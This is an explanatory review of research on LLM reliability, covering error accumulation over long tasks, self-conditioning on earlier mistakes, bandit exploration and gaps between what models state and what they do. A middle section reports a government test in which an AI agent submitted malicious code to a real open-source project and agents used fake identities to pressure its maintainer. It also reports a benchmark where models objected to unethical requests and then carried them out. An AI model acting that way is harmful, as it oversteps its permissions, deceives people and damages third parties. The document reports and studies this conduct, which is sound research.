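Horizon length is the number of steps at which a model's chance of an error-free run falls below a set level, s. Suppose that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting H steps right in a row is p^H. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

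p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99). At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon about ten times as long. The illusion in the paper's title is that such an improvement, for example from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, looks tiny on a benchmark of short questions.

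### Accuracy falls during the run

Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models got one word per turn and had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

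Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, so the formula's main assumption doesn't hold. A small rise in the error rate makes a big difference. If a model's error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, its chance of an error-free run drops below 50% at step 29. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) also uses an error rate that rises steadily with depth, and Raju and Netrapalli's noise formula makes long tasks fail sooner than a constant error rate would.

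Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge and most of the smaller models already found the first turn easy. This may be because large networks contain redundant circuits whose errors partly cancel out. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this effect by taking a majority vote among many answers from Gemma 3 12B, but it helped only a little.

Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two given numbers, so the individual operations were not the problem. Accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

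### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors in long tasks tend to cluster, but clustering doesn't show that one error causes the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding system built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edit may have misled the model, or the task may have been hard.

To separate these possibilities, Sinha and colleagues gave models an invented record of earlier turns, in which a chosen share of the answers attributed to the model was wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. If length alone caused the decline, accuracy would not depend on the share of wrong answers.

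The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, so length itself mattered. Accuracy also fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. A model trained to predict text is likely to continue a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still did worse when it contained some.

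The scoring would seem to mark a turn wrong when a model noticed an earlier mistake and gave the true total, because that answer would not follow from the previous one. This probably explains little of the effect in models that answer directly, since even the large ones could not reliably add more than six dictionary values at once.

A wrong value can also persist without causing new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number each record in a list. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval added 10 to one of the model's earlier numbers, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Giving it the correct count before each message fixed the error within two steps. Under the running-sum scoring, a model that kept adding 1 to the wrong number would make no further errors, so self-conditioning is a stronger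 effect than copying.

### What thinking changes

Versions of Qwen3 that write a long chain of thought did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation. But they also removed the earlier chains of thought from the history, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the removal.

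Even with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, Gemma 3 models got worse when their history contained errors. Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results, partly because the checks used up space and contained mistakes.

Deleting all but the most recent turns did help. This works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the last one and the new words, but it can hurt performance on other tasks. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code. This required carrying four numbers through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. The model succeeded in 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code, whereas a constant 99% accuracy per call would give a success rate of only 14%. When its earlier reasoning was removed from its context, its success rate fell sharply.

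Hiding a model's mistake can also lower its accuracy when the effects of the mistake remain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that had saved a wrong value while using software tools. Rewriting the history to show the right value, without correcting the saved one, reduced accuracy on the remaining items from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the mistake raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

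Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six. The reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps, and Claude's about one in 1,900. Those rates equal per-step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that few short tests could detect. The lengths are rough because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 samples for each of the leading models. The lengths also can't be compared directly with the 15-turn result, which used a 50% threshold and one word per turn.

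A network could in theory add a whole list in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which probably can't be shortened this way. Models without a chain of thought failed even with two matrices, and allowing a chain of thought again helped a great deal.

### Ninety-five lines of arithmetic

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested 15 models on 55,000 arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. They used openly available models, from one with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5, and no commercial frontier models. Each step combines two earlier values. With inputs S1 = 8 and S2 = 7, one of the procedures runs:

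1. S3 = S1 + S2 = 15
2. S4 = S3 − S2 = 8
3. S5 = S4 − S2 = 1
4. S6 = S4 − S2 = 1
5. S7 = S2 + S5 = 8

The prompt gives the formulas and inputs, and the model has to return S7.

Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95, a much gentler decline than the horizon formula gives. A 63% success rate over five steps implies about 91% accuracy per step, which would leave a success rate of only 0.02% at 95 steps. Strong models and easy procedures can keep the average up long after weaker models and harder procedures have failed. Overall accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral-7B to 60% for gpt-oss-120b, and procedures with only addition or only subtraction scored about 35 points higher than those with only multiplication or only division.

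A right answer also doesn't guarantee right steps. In the example, nothing depends on S6, so a model could get it wrong and still return 8. Panda and colleagues checked every written step for the ten models that usually showed their work. For seven of them, 12% to 20% of the examples had a correct answer and at least one incorrect step.

Among these ten models, the share of steps completed correctly before the first error fell from 89% in 5-step procedures (about 4 steps) to 28% in 95-step ones (about 27 steps). A constant accuracy of 96.5% per step would give shares of 90% and 28%, so these two figures aren't evidence that steps become harder in longer procedures.

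The types of error are better evidence of a change. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but mistakes in tracking the procedure, such as using the wrong variable or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors.

Having to use an older result also lowers accuracy by itself. Panda and colleagues varied how far back a step had to look for an earlier result. In the example, step 5 uses S5 instead of the more recent S6, a look-back of two. On procedures with mixed operations, the ten models' accuracy fell from 32% at a look-back of one to 22% at seven, and the share of first errors that came from using the wrong variable rose from 15% to 24%.

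### Overflow, division by zero and rounding

Long chains of multiplication and division can produce very large numbers or a division by zero, so a model might fail for reasons unrelated to following the procedure. About 6% of the examples contained an infinite or undefined value. Leaving out these examples changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.5 points.

The program that generated the correct answers could omit steps from the answer key. As printed in the paper, it skips any step that raises an error, and dividing by zero raises one in ordinary Python. A skipped division would not produce an infinite value, so the check might miss it.

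Large numbers matter more. When every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% for procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% for those of 85 to 95. When the largest value was between 10 million and 10 trillion, accuracy was only 32.2% even for procedures of 5 to 15 steps. The size of the numbers explains part of the overall decline, but accuracy also clearly falls with length when the numbers are small.

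Some of the step results depend heavily on how much rounding error is allowed. Panda and colleagues allowed an error of 0.1% and checked each step against the model's own earlier values, so that one rounded number would not make every later step count as wrong. With a tolerance of 1%, the share of steps that Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, completed before its first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1%. Most of its apparent early failures were small approximations. For Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model, the share rose only from 42.3% to 43.0%.

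### Stopping early and skipping steps

Under-execution means carrying out fewer steps than the procedure contains. A model might stop at step 60 of 95 and give the value it has reached as the answer, or jump from step 20 to step 30. All 15 models had a larger share of under-executed outputs on the longest procedures than on the shortest, by about 25 percentage points on average and by 54 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

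Panda and colleagues applied the label by counting visible steps. They inspected 150 outputs and found that the count was right in 132. Most of the mistakes were overcounts, in which a model had copied out steps without calculating them.

But a model may perform a step without writing it down. The prompt included instructions both to show every step and to output only the answer. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs.

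Under-execution also often follows another mistake. For nine of the ten models that usually showed their work, it was the first error in less than 4% of outputs. Getting these models to continue would therefore correct few answers.

The MD5 experiment gives clearer evidence of skipping, because a log records every tool call. Thirty-four runs produced a code and 71 did not, including some that the researchers aborted during development. Nearly half of the 71 stopped within the first 24 calls. Pai and Xian found that seven longer runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, which no successful run did. This doesn't look like a series of independent slips, since random mistakes would not keep removing the same eight rounds.

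### Stating a procedure and finishing it

Models were not asked to explain the procedure in either the running-sum study or the arithmetic benchmark, so neither directly measures a gap between explanation and application. But the prompts already supplied all the information about the steps that a perfect statement of the procedure would contain. A model's ability to state the procedure correctly is therefore weak evidence of how many steps it can carry out.

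A mistake at step 40 is also weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the procedure. Someone adding 95 numbers in their head will probably make a mistake even if they know how to add. GPT-4o's failure to find a rhyme is different because the model needed to apply the rule only once. Neither study tested people, so it is unclear how much of the decline is specific to models.

One of Mistral-7B's errors in Panda and colleagues' study is harder to explain as a slip in a long calculation. Given the five-step procedure above, the model first answered 12. It then worked through every step correctly and reached 8, but again gave 12 as its answer.

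## Naming the best or right action and taking another

A model shows a knowing-doing gap when it names the best or right action and then takes a different one. Mistral-7B showed a small gap of this kind when it reached 8 and then answered 12. Researchers have measured the gap mainly in games, where they can calculate the best move, and with unethical requests, where the right action is to refuse.

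### Buttons with unknown rewards

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) told language models that they were in a room with coloured buttons. Each button gave a random reward around its own fixed average, and the model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. A model that keeps pressing the best button so far may miss a better one, but trying the others uses up presses.

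The upper-confidence-bound rule handles this trade-off by giving every button a value and pressing the one with the highest:

value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent presses that button and slowly grows while the agent presses others. For an untried button, n is 0 and the rule treats the value as infinite, so the agent tries every button once before it repeats any.

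These are the values after 11 presses in one of the study's examples:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 |
| Any other | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The rule therefore requires pressing an untried button next. If blue and green were the only buttons, it would choose green by a small margin. One more press of green with an average reward would lower green's value to 1.58 and raise blue's to 1.60, and the rule would switch to blue.

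### The right values and the wrong button

Schmied and colleagues gave this history to Google's Gemma 2 27B and prompted it to write down the rule, calculate the values and act on them. The model stated the rule correctly and gave the untried buttons infinite value. It miscalculated the other two values, as 1.17 and 1.47, but put them in the right order. It then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green. Its stated reason was that the untried buttons were a high priority, but green's value was "high enough to warrant another try".

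The researchers had the model play 64 bandits in this way. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button it gave the highest value really had the highest value. They called a press optimal if it followed the rule, and greedy if it chose the button with the highest value among those already tried. A press that fitted both descriptions counted as optimal.

| Reasoning | Greedy press | Optimal press | Other press |
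|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The percentages are shares of all presses. The top row adds up to about 90%, although Schmied and colleagues give the share of correct reasoning as 87% in one place and 89% in another. After correct reasoning, the model made the greedy press 64% of the time (58.1 ÷ 90.3) and the optimal one 24% of the time. After incorrect reasoning, it made the optimal press only 6% of the time, so the calculation had some bearing on what it did.

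Under these definitions, a press can count as greedy only while some button is still untried, because after that the highest value among the tried buttons is the highest value overall. The specific gap is therefore that the model keeps avoiding buttons it has never pressed. A model that never tries the last button can repeat the same mistake until press 50, so the 3,200 presses are much weaker evidence than 3,200 separate decisions would be.

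The test of knowing is also fairly easy, because while a button is untried, the model only has to notice that it has never pressed it. In the example, the model wrongly concluded that green had the highest value, which contradicted its own list, and then pressed green. The mistake was in the step from the values to the conclusion, and the action followed the conclusion. A stricter measure would count how often the press contradicted the conclusion, but Schmied and colleagues don't report this. They also don't explain how they scored ties between untried buttons, so some of the "other" presses may have followed the rule.

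The findings remained similar with clearer instructions, including prompts that told the model to prioritise untried buttons and explained that an infinite value is strictly better than any other. It is therefore unlikely that the model simply didn't know what the rule required.

Pressing green was the wrong action because the prompt told the model to follow the rule, though the greedy press was arguably a sensible use of limited time. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the two larger Gemma models lost less reward than the rule did, because trying every button takes up much of the game.

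Models also explored too little when nobody mentioned the rule. With ten coloured buttons, the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 tried 6.5 on average, and the 2B version tried four. Doubling the game to 100 presses made no difference for the 2B and 27B models. When the options had numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost nine of the ten, so its exploration partly depended on labels that had nothing to do with the rewards. When a program made the 27B model try every button first, it did nearly as well as the rule, so it could use the information but did not collect it on its own.

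*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in small models that answer questions about scientific papers. A model may correctly conclude that the answer is probably in another section but then repeat the same search.

### What training on rewards changed

Schmied and colleagues next trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. The models wrote their reasoning and pressed a button, and the training made them more likely to repeat reasoning and presses that led to higher rewards. The tests used bandits that the models had not seen.

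The share of buttons that the 2B model tried fell over the first 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it was 12 percentage points higher than at the start. Both models generally lost less reward after training, though in one case reported in the appendix, the untrained 9B model did better than the trained one. Trying new buttons can reduce the total reward in a game of only 50 presses. Adding a bonus of 1 for each new button raised the share tried from 50% to 70%.

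Training also weakened the 2B model's tendency to press whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when another had given higher rewards. In histories with up to ten repetitions of one button, the share of such presses fell from 70% to 35%, but it remained high when there were many repetitions. This tendency resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in running sums, where models with mistakes in their history went on to make more mistakes.

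Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their measurements don't establish this. They measured the gap only in the 27B model, because the smaller models had trouble calculating the values, and they used reinforcement learning only on the smaller ones. The trained models explored more and usually earned more, but a model could learn to press untried buttons without getting any better at acting on its own calculations.

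Another of their experiments shows that this is possible. They trained the 2B model to imitate the upper-confidence-bound rule, either with written calculations or with button presses alone, and both versions did about as well as the rule itself. But reinforcement learning without a chain of thought barely brought the model up to the level of an untrained one that reasoned first, so written reasoning seems to help when a model has to learn from rewards. Such training isn't guaranteed to increase exploration, either. The full title of *When Greedy Wins*, a later study of training on bandits, refers to an "emergent exploitation bias".

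### Two cafés and an invisible rival

Singh's study of competing firms appears to show a much larger gap, because GPT-4.1-mini almost never carried out the strategies it described correctly. The study uses the economist Harold Hotelling's model of competition, in which customers are spread over an area and each buys from the firm with the lowest total of price and travel cost. In Singh's version, two cafés compete in a square with one-kilometre sides, and walking to a café costs $1 times the square of the distance in kilometres.

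The 135 judgments come from three questions. Each shows past rounds of competition and asks the model to work out what a rival is doing and how to respond. The models answered in writing and did not play any rounds, so carrying out a strategy meant deriving the right answer from the data, which is closer to solving a problem than to choosing an action.

Singh's claim that one of the five prompts closed the gap for GPT-5-mini sits badly with the gap of four responses listed for the same prompt. Converting the percentages for all five prompts into numbers of responses, out of 27 each, helps to explain the discrepancy:

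| Prompt | Described | Carried out | Listed gap | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 10 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Commit to principles first | 9 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Look for contradictions between answers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate principles, predictions and decision | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Attack one's own answer | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

For every prompt, the listed gap is larger than the difference between the first two columns, so it presumably counts the responses that described the right strategy but failed to carry it out. Subtracting the gap from the first column gives the last column.

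On this reading, separation did not close the gap. With it, GPT-5-mini carried out three of the seven strategies it described correctly, compared with two of ten without extra instructions. That may be an improvement, but the samples are too small to be sure. Across all five prompts, it carried out eight of the 36 strategies it described correctly. It also executed the right strategy in 12 of the 99 responses that did not describe it correctly.

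Two of the three questions have a more basic problem, which is that their data contradict the model of competition they describe. No two points in the square are more than √2 kilometres apart, so walking to a café costs at most $2. In one question, the rival's location and price are hidden, and 42% of tourists come to your café when you charge $30. For anyone to prefer your café at that price, the rival must be charging at least $28. If you cut your price to $25, your café costs every tourist at most $27, including the walk, so all of them should come, but in the question's data only 55% do.

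In another question, a quarter of the tourists still choose your café when you charge $35 and the rival charges $21, although none of them could save enough walking to justify paying $14 more. A model that applied the theory strictly could not account for these data. Some answers may have earned credit for describing the rival's behaviour qualitatively, but one success in 135 is poor evidence that GPT-4.1-mini could not apply a strategy it understood.

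### An attack on a real software project

Researchers can compare what a model does with what it judges to be the right thing to do. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, produced a case that calls for this comparison.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking ability in which AI agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents had also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue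 actions* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and flagged 19.

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. The attack alone does not show a gap between knowing and doing, because a model might attack without judging the attack wrong, or might believe the target is part of the exercise.

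To establish a gap, researchers would also have to ask the model what it thinks of such attacks. If it called them harmful in a separate conversation, that would show that it can recognise the harm, but not that it considered the harm while attacking.

### Objecting to a request and carrying it out

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' actions match their words within a single session. The researchers gave 30 models clearly unethical workplace requests and access to 21 ordinary software tools. One request was to set a hiring system to show only male candidates and to keep the reason off the record. The researchers combined 108 such scenarios with five languages, six levels or kinds of social pressure and two sets of general instructions, for a total of 194,400 trials across the 30 models.

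In 16,822 trials, a model made a substantive tool call, one that could do more than look something up and included some real content. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged that in 8.57% of these trials, or about 1,440, the model made a harmful call and also refused or raised an ethical objection. In one trial, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal.

This percentage is not the share of refusals that models break. In more than 176,000 trials, the model made no tool call. If at least half of those were refusals, models that refused or objected went on to take the harmful action less than 2% of the time. Two models, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3.1-8B, produced about half of the mismatches, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never made a substantive call.

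The rate is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand, confirming only two-thirds of the mismatches o4-mini had identified among them and finding others it had missed. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of 12.9%, with a 95% interval of 4.9% to 24.1%.

An objection is also hard to distinguish from a warning. In Chinese, Llama-3.3-70B applied the male-only filter and added that it might be subject to legal restrictions. The judge counted this as plain compliance.

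The judge read the model's final text alongside all its tool calls, so its label does not show whether the model objected before or after acting. A model that objected first acted against its stated judgment, but one that acted first may have recognised the problem too late, much as GPT-4o wrote its line before recognising that it did not rhyme. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, those in 69% of the mismatched cases changed the company's files or records.

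### Three reasons for acting against a judgment

A model may fail to recall its judgment when it matters. People who had read about the general and the fortress often didn't think of the story when asked how to treat a tumour, and a model may likewise not consider whether an attack is wrong during a hacking task. The results of Lumen-bench are consistent with this. Models took harmful actions in 13.64% of trials with neutral instructions, compared with 2.76% when they were told to evaluate requests carefully and refuse unethical ones. But the models may have been following the order to refuse rather than recalling their own judgment. A better test would be to ask the model for its judgment just before it acts, without telling it what to do. If harmful actions became rarer, failure to recall the judgment would be a likely cause of the earlier ones.

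A reminder should help much less if the model retrieves the judgment but something else has more influence on its choice. Gemma chose green after writing that the untried buttons had infinite value. A learned tendency to repeat whatever has brought high rewards could influence the next word more than the calculation does, without any deliberate weighing of reasons.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of a reminder more directly, using tasks that models could attempt themselves or hand over to a tool or a person. In subjects where a model was relatively weak, it went ahead alone and got the answer wrong 60% of the time. Showing models their own scores did not significantly reduce these failures, so having the relevant knowledge in the prompt was not enough. An outside program that controlled when a model could proceed cut the rate to 14.3%. Part of that drop is automatic, because a question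 the program hands over cannot count as the model's failure.

The model may also not be trying to do the task well. On a single task, this can look the same as inability, so researchers need to compare similar, equally hard tasks that differ in their stated purpose. If a model writes worse code whenever the prompt states a purpose the model objects to, lack of ability cannot explain the difference.

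## Producing good work that the model cannot judge or answer questions about

GPT-4 wrote a good story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house. When researchers asked about the story, it said the friends had sketched only one design. West, Lu and colleagues use this example in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) to argue that models can learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding that people normally need to produce it. The opposite happened with GPT-4o's bad rhyme, which the model wrote badly but then judged correctly.

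### A comparison with people

Let g be a measure of how well someone generates answers on a task t, and u a measure of how well they understand such answers. The hypothesis is

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large margin. In words, a person who generates as well as the model would understand clearly more than the model does.

The hypothesis of West and colleagues can hold even for a model that is better at understanding than at generating. For example, if a model and a group of people both write correct answers 80% of the time, but the model picks the correct answer from a list 85% of the time and the people 95%, the hypothesis holds because the model is ten points worse than the people at picking. Most later work on "generation-verification gaps" compares two abilities of the same model without a human baseline, so results that seem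 to contradict West and colleagues may be compatible with theirs.

West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In the selective test, a model that can write a summary, for example, has to pick the right summary from several. In the interrogative test, it has to answer questions about something it has written.

The selective test covered 13 language datasets, spanning dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. Crowd workers judged whether the generated answers were correct. On ten of the datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at generating answers but trailed them at selecting answers. Both models did so on seven.

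For two datasets, the researchers also varied how subtle the wrong options were. On summaries, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong options were far off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate throughout. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so if there were no more than four, GPT-4 must have favored the subtly wrong options over the correct one.

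A model writing a summary does not face these subtle options. It can leave out details it might get wrong, while a model choosing between summaries must judge whatever options the researchers give it. Almost any model would do worse at choosing than at writing if the options were hard enough, so the fall to 19% is informative mainly because people's scores did not fall too.

### Where the human baseline came from

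West and colleagues based their score for human generation on the datasets' reference answers, which people had written earlier. Crowd workers rated those answers for correctness and also did the selection task. The hypothesis concerns people who generate as well as a model, but nobody in the study both wrote answers and selected them.

This also weakens another of the paper's findings, that generation and selection scores are more closely correlated in people than in GPT-4. The correlation is across tasks, not individuals, and part of the human correlation results from how the scores are defined. The human generation score is how often workers consider the reference answer correct, and the selection score is how often they pick that same answer, so a dataset with poor reference answers will lower both. GPT-4's generation score depends on answers that GPT-4 wrote, so it has no such connection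 to the selection score.

In the interrogative test, a model might write an article from a one-sentence summary and then pick the best summary of its article. West and colleagues used only texts that people had judged to be correct. People answered the questions about these texts more accurately than the models that had written them, which is good evidence that the questions were fair. But West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

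That is reasonable for a story someone has just written, but less safe for expert work in general. The German psychologists who misread p-values presumably reported them correctly in their papers, and physics students who earned an A had solved exam problems that relied on laws they misunderstood.

People can also condemn in others a judgment that they make themselves. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on problems that call for Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The models reasoned about as well as people, but criticised the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who gave the same answer. People do this too, though less strongly. Some of this criticism may be consistent, because one can think an inference is statistically sound and still object to someone drawing it.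 Even so, the human results suggest that the right human baseline for judging one's own kind of work is below 100%.

The study's image results are weaker evidence about any one model, because Midjourney produced the pictures and other systems, such as CLIP, had to select or describe them. Errors by those systems do not show that Midjourney failed to understand the pictures it made.

### Models that label their own examples

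Comparing a model with itself avoids the need for a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues did this in two ways, first by testing for what they call incoherence. They asked a model to write either an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, or something that is not an example. In a separate query, they showed the model its own text and asked whether it was an example. Incoherence is the share of cases in which the model's answer doesn't match what it was asked to write, doubled to correct for chance.

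Measuring incoherence was meant to distinguish two explanations of the errors on the 32 concepts. A model might misunderstand a concept consistently, like a person who believes haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern. It would then write bad haikus and approve of them, and its incoherence would be zero. Or it might apply different notions of the concept on different occasions, which would produce disagreement between its work and its judgments of that work.

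The average score was 0.22, which means models disagreed with their own labels about 11% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed about three times as often, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever did.

A disagreement does not show whether the model made its mistake in writing or in judging. For example, GPT-4o might try to write a slant rhyme, produce two words that do not rhyme at all, and then correctly reject them. Agreement does not prove understanding either. Gemini 2.0 failed 41% of the generation tasks in the main benchmark but disagreed with its own labels only about 5% of the time. Either it consistently misunderstood some of the concepts, or many of its failures came from extra constraints in the benchmark that the incoherence test did not include.

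### Models that mark their own answers

The second procedure starts from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model got one right, Mancoridis and colleagues had it write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. They then asked the model, in a fresh query, whether each answer was correct. They also had it write slightly incorrect answers and marked it down for accepting those, so that it could not do well by approving everything.

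The average score was 0.62. This is doubled too, so models disagreed with the expected verdict on about 31% of the answers.

Claude, for instance, correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, one of whom says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the pair were third cousins, but later marked this answer wrong. The brothers are the pair's great-grandfathers. The children of brothers are first cousins, their grandchildren second cousins and their great-grandchildren third cousins, so the answer was correct.

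Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on how often models misunderstand. A model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake, because either the answer or the rejection is wrong. The procedure misses every case in which the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, so the true number of mistakes should be higher.

The argument works for questions about cousins but not for questions with more than one defensible answer. Asked for the main cause of the First World War, a model might name the system of alliances and later mark that answer wrong in favor of nationalism, though historians could defend either. The slightly incorrect answers raise the same problem, because a model may change a detail so small that it is reasonable to accept the answer.

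If a fifth of the questions were so open that the verdict matched the expected one only half the time, they would account for 10 of the 31 percentage points, and models would still have disagreed with themselves on 26% of the clear questions. Ambiguity could explain the whole result only if 62% of the questions were that open, which seems unlikely for questions modelled on an exam. Most of the figure therefore probably reflects real mistakes, although it is not strictly a lower bound.

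The 0.62 is also a bound on questions with at least one mistake, and a model has two chances to make one on each question. A model that answered wrongly 19% of the time and marked its answers wrongly 19% of the time, independently, would disagree with itself on 31% of its answers. This makes the 0.62 hard to compare with the 0.55 for classification in the main benchmark, where a model had only one chance per question to make a mistake.

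The two tests also rank the models very differently. These are the shares of cases in which a model disagreed with the expected label, before doubling:

| Model | Labelling its own examples | Marking its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |

Gemini is among the best on one test and the worst on the other, so the two tests probably don't both measure a general tendency to hold conflicting notions of a concept. The results may differ because it can be obvious that something is not a slant rhyme, whereas a slightly incorrect answer is designed to be hard to spot. A lenient marker would do well on the first test and badly on the second, much as GPT-4 could reject summaries that were far off topic but not subtly wrong ones. Neither score measures correctness, so training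 a model to make its answers and verdicts agree could lower both scores without making it right more often.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Many researchers have found the opposite: models verify answers better than they generate them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this arises by training models on invented facts, which could not have been in their earlier training data. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

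The researchers trained eight open models, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 150 facts, each worded in ten ways. The training data contained only statements of the facts. The researchers then tested generation by asking what cures the disease, and verification by asking whether Hoibalbali cures it and whether some other substance does. The verification score gave equal weight to accepting the right answer and rejecting the wrong one.

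All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. Verification accuracy rose well above chance while generation accuracy was still close to zero, so the gap was not just due to the different scores expected from guessing (50% for verification and about 0% for generation). The gap usually closed with more training, but the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end.

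Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. Larger models and models that had trained longer on the invented facts kept more of their ability to verify them.

In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answers in the training sentences so that a different substance cured the disease. The models soon gave the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to verify, they accepted both, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences had not stated that the old answer was false. Generation was therefore ahead of verification for facts that replaced older ones, although in the same eight models verification was ahead for new facts.

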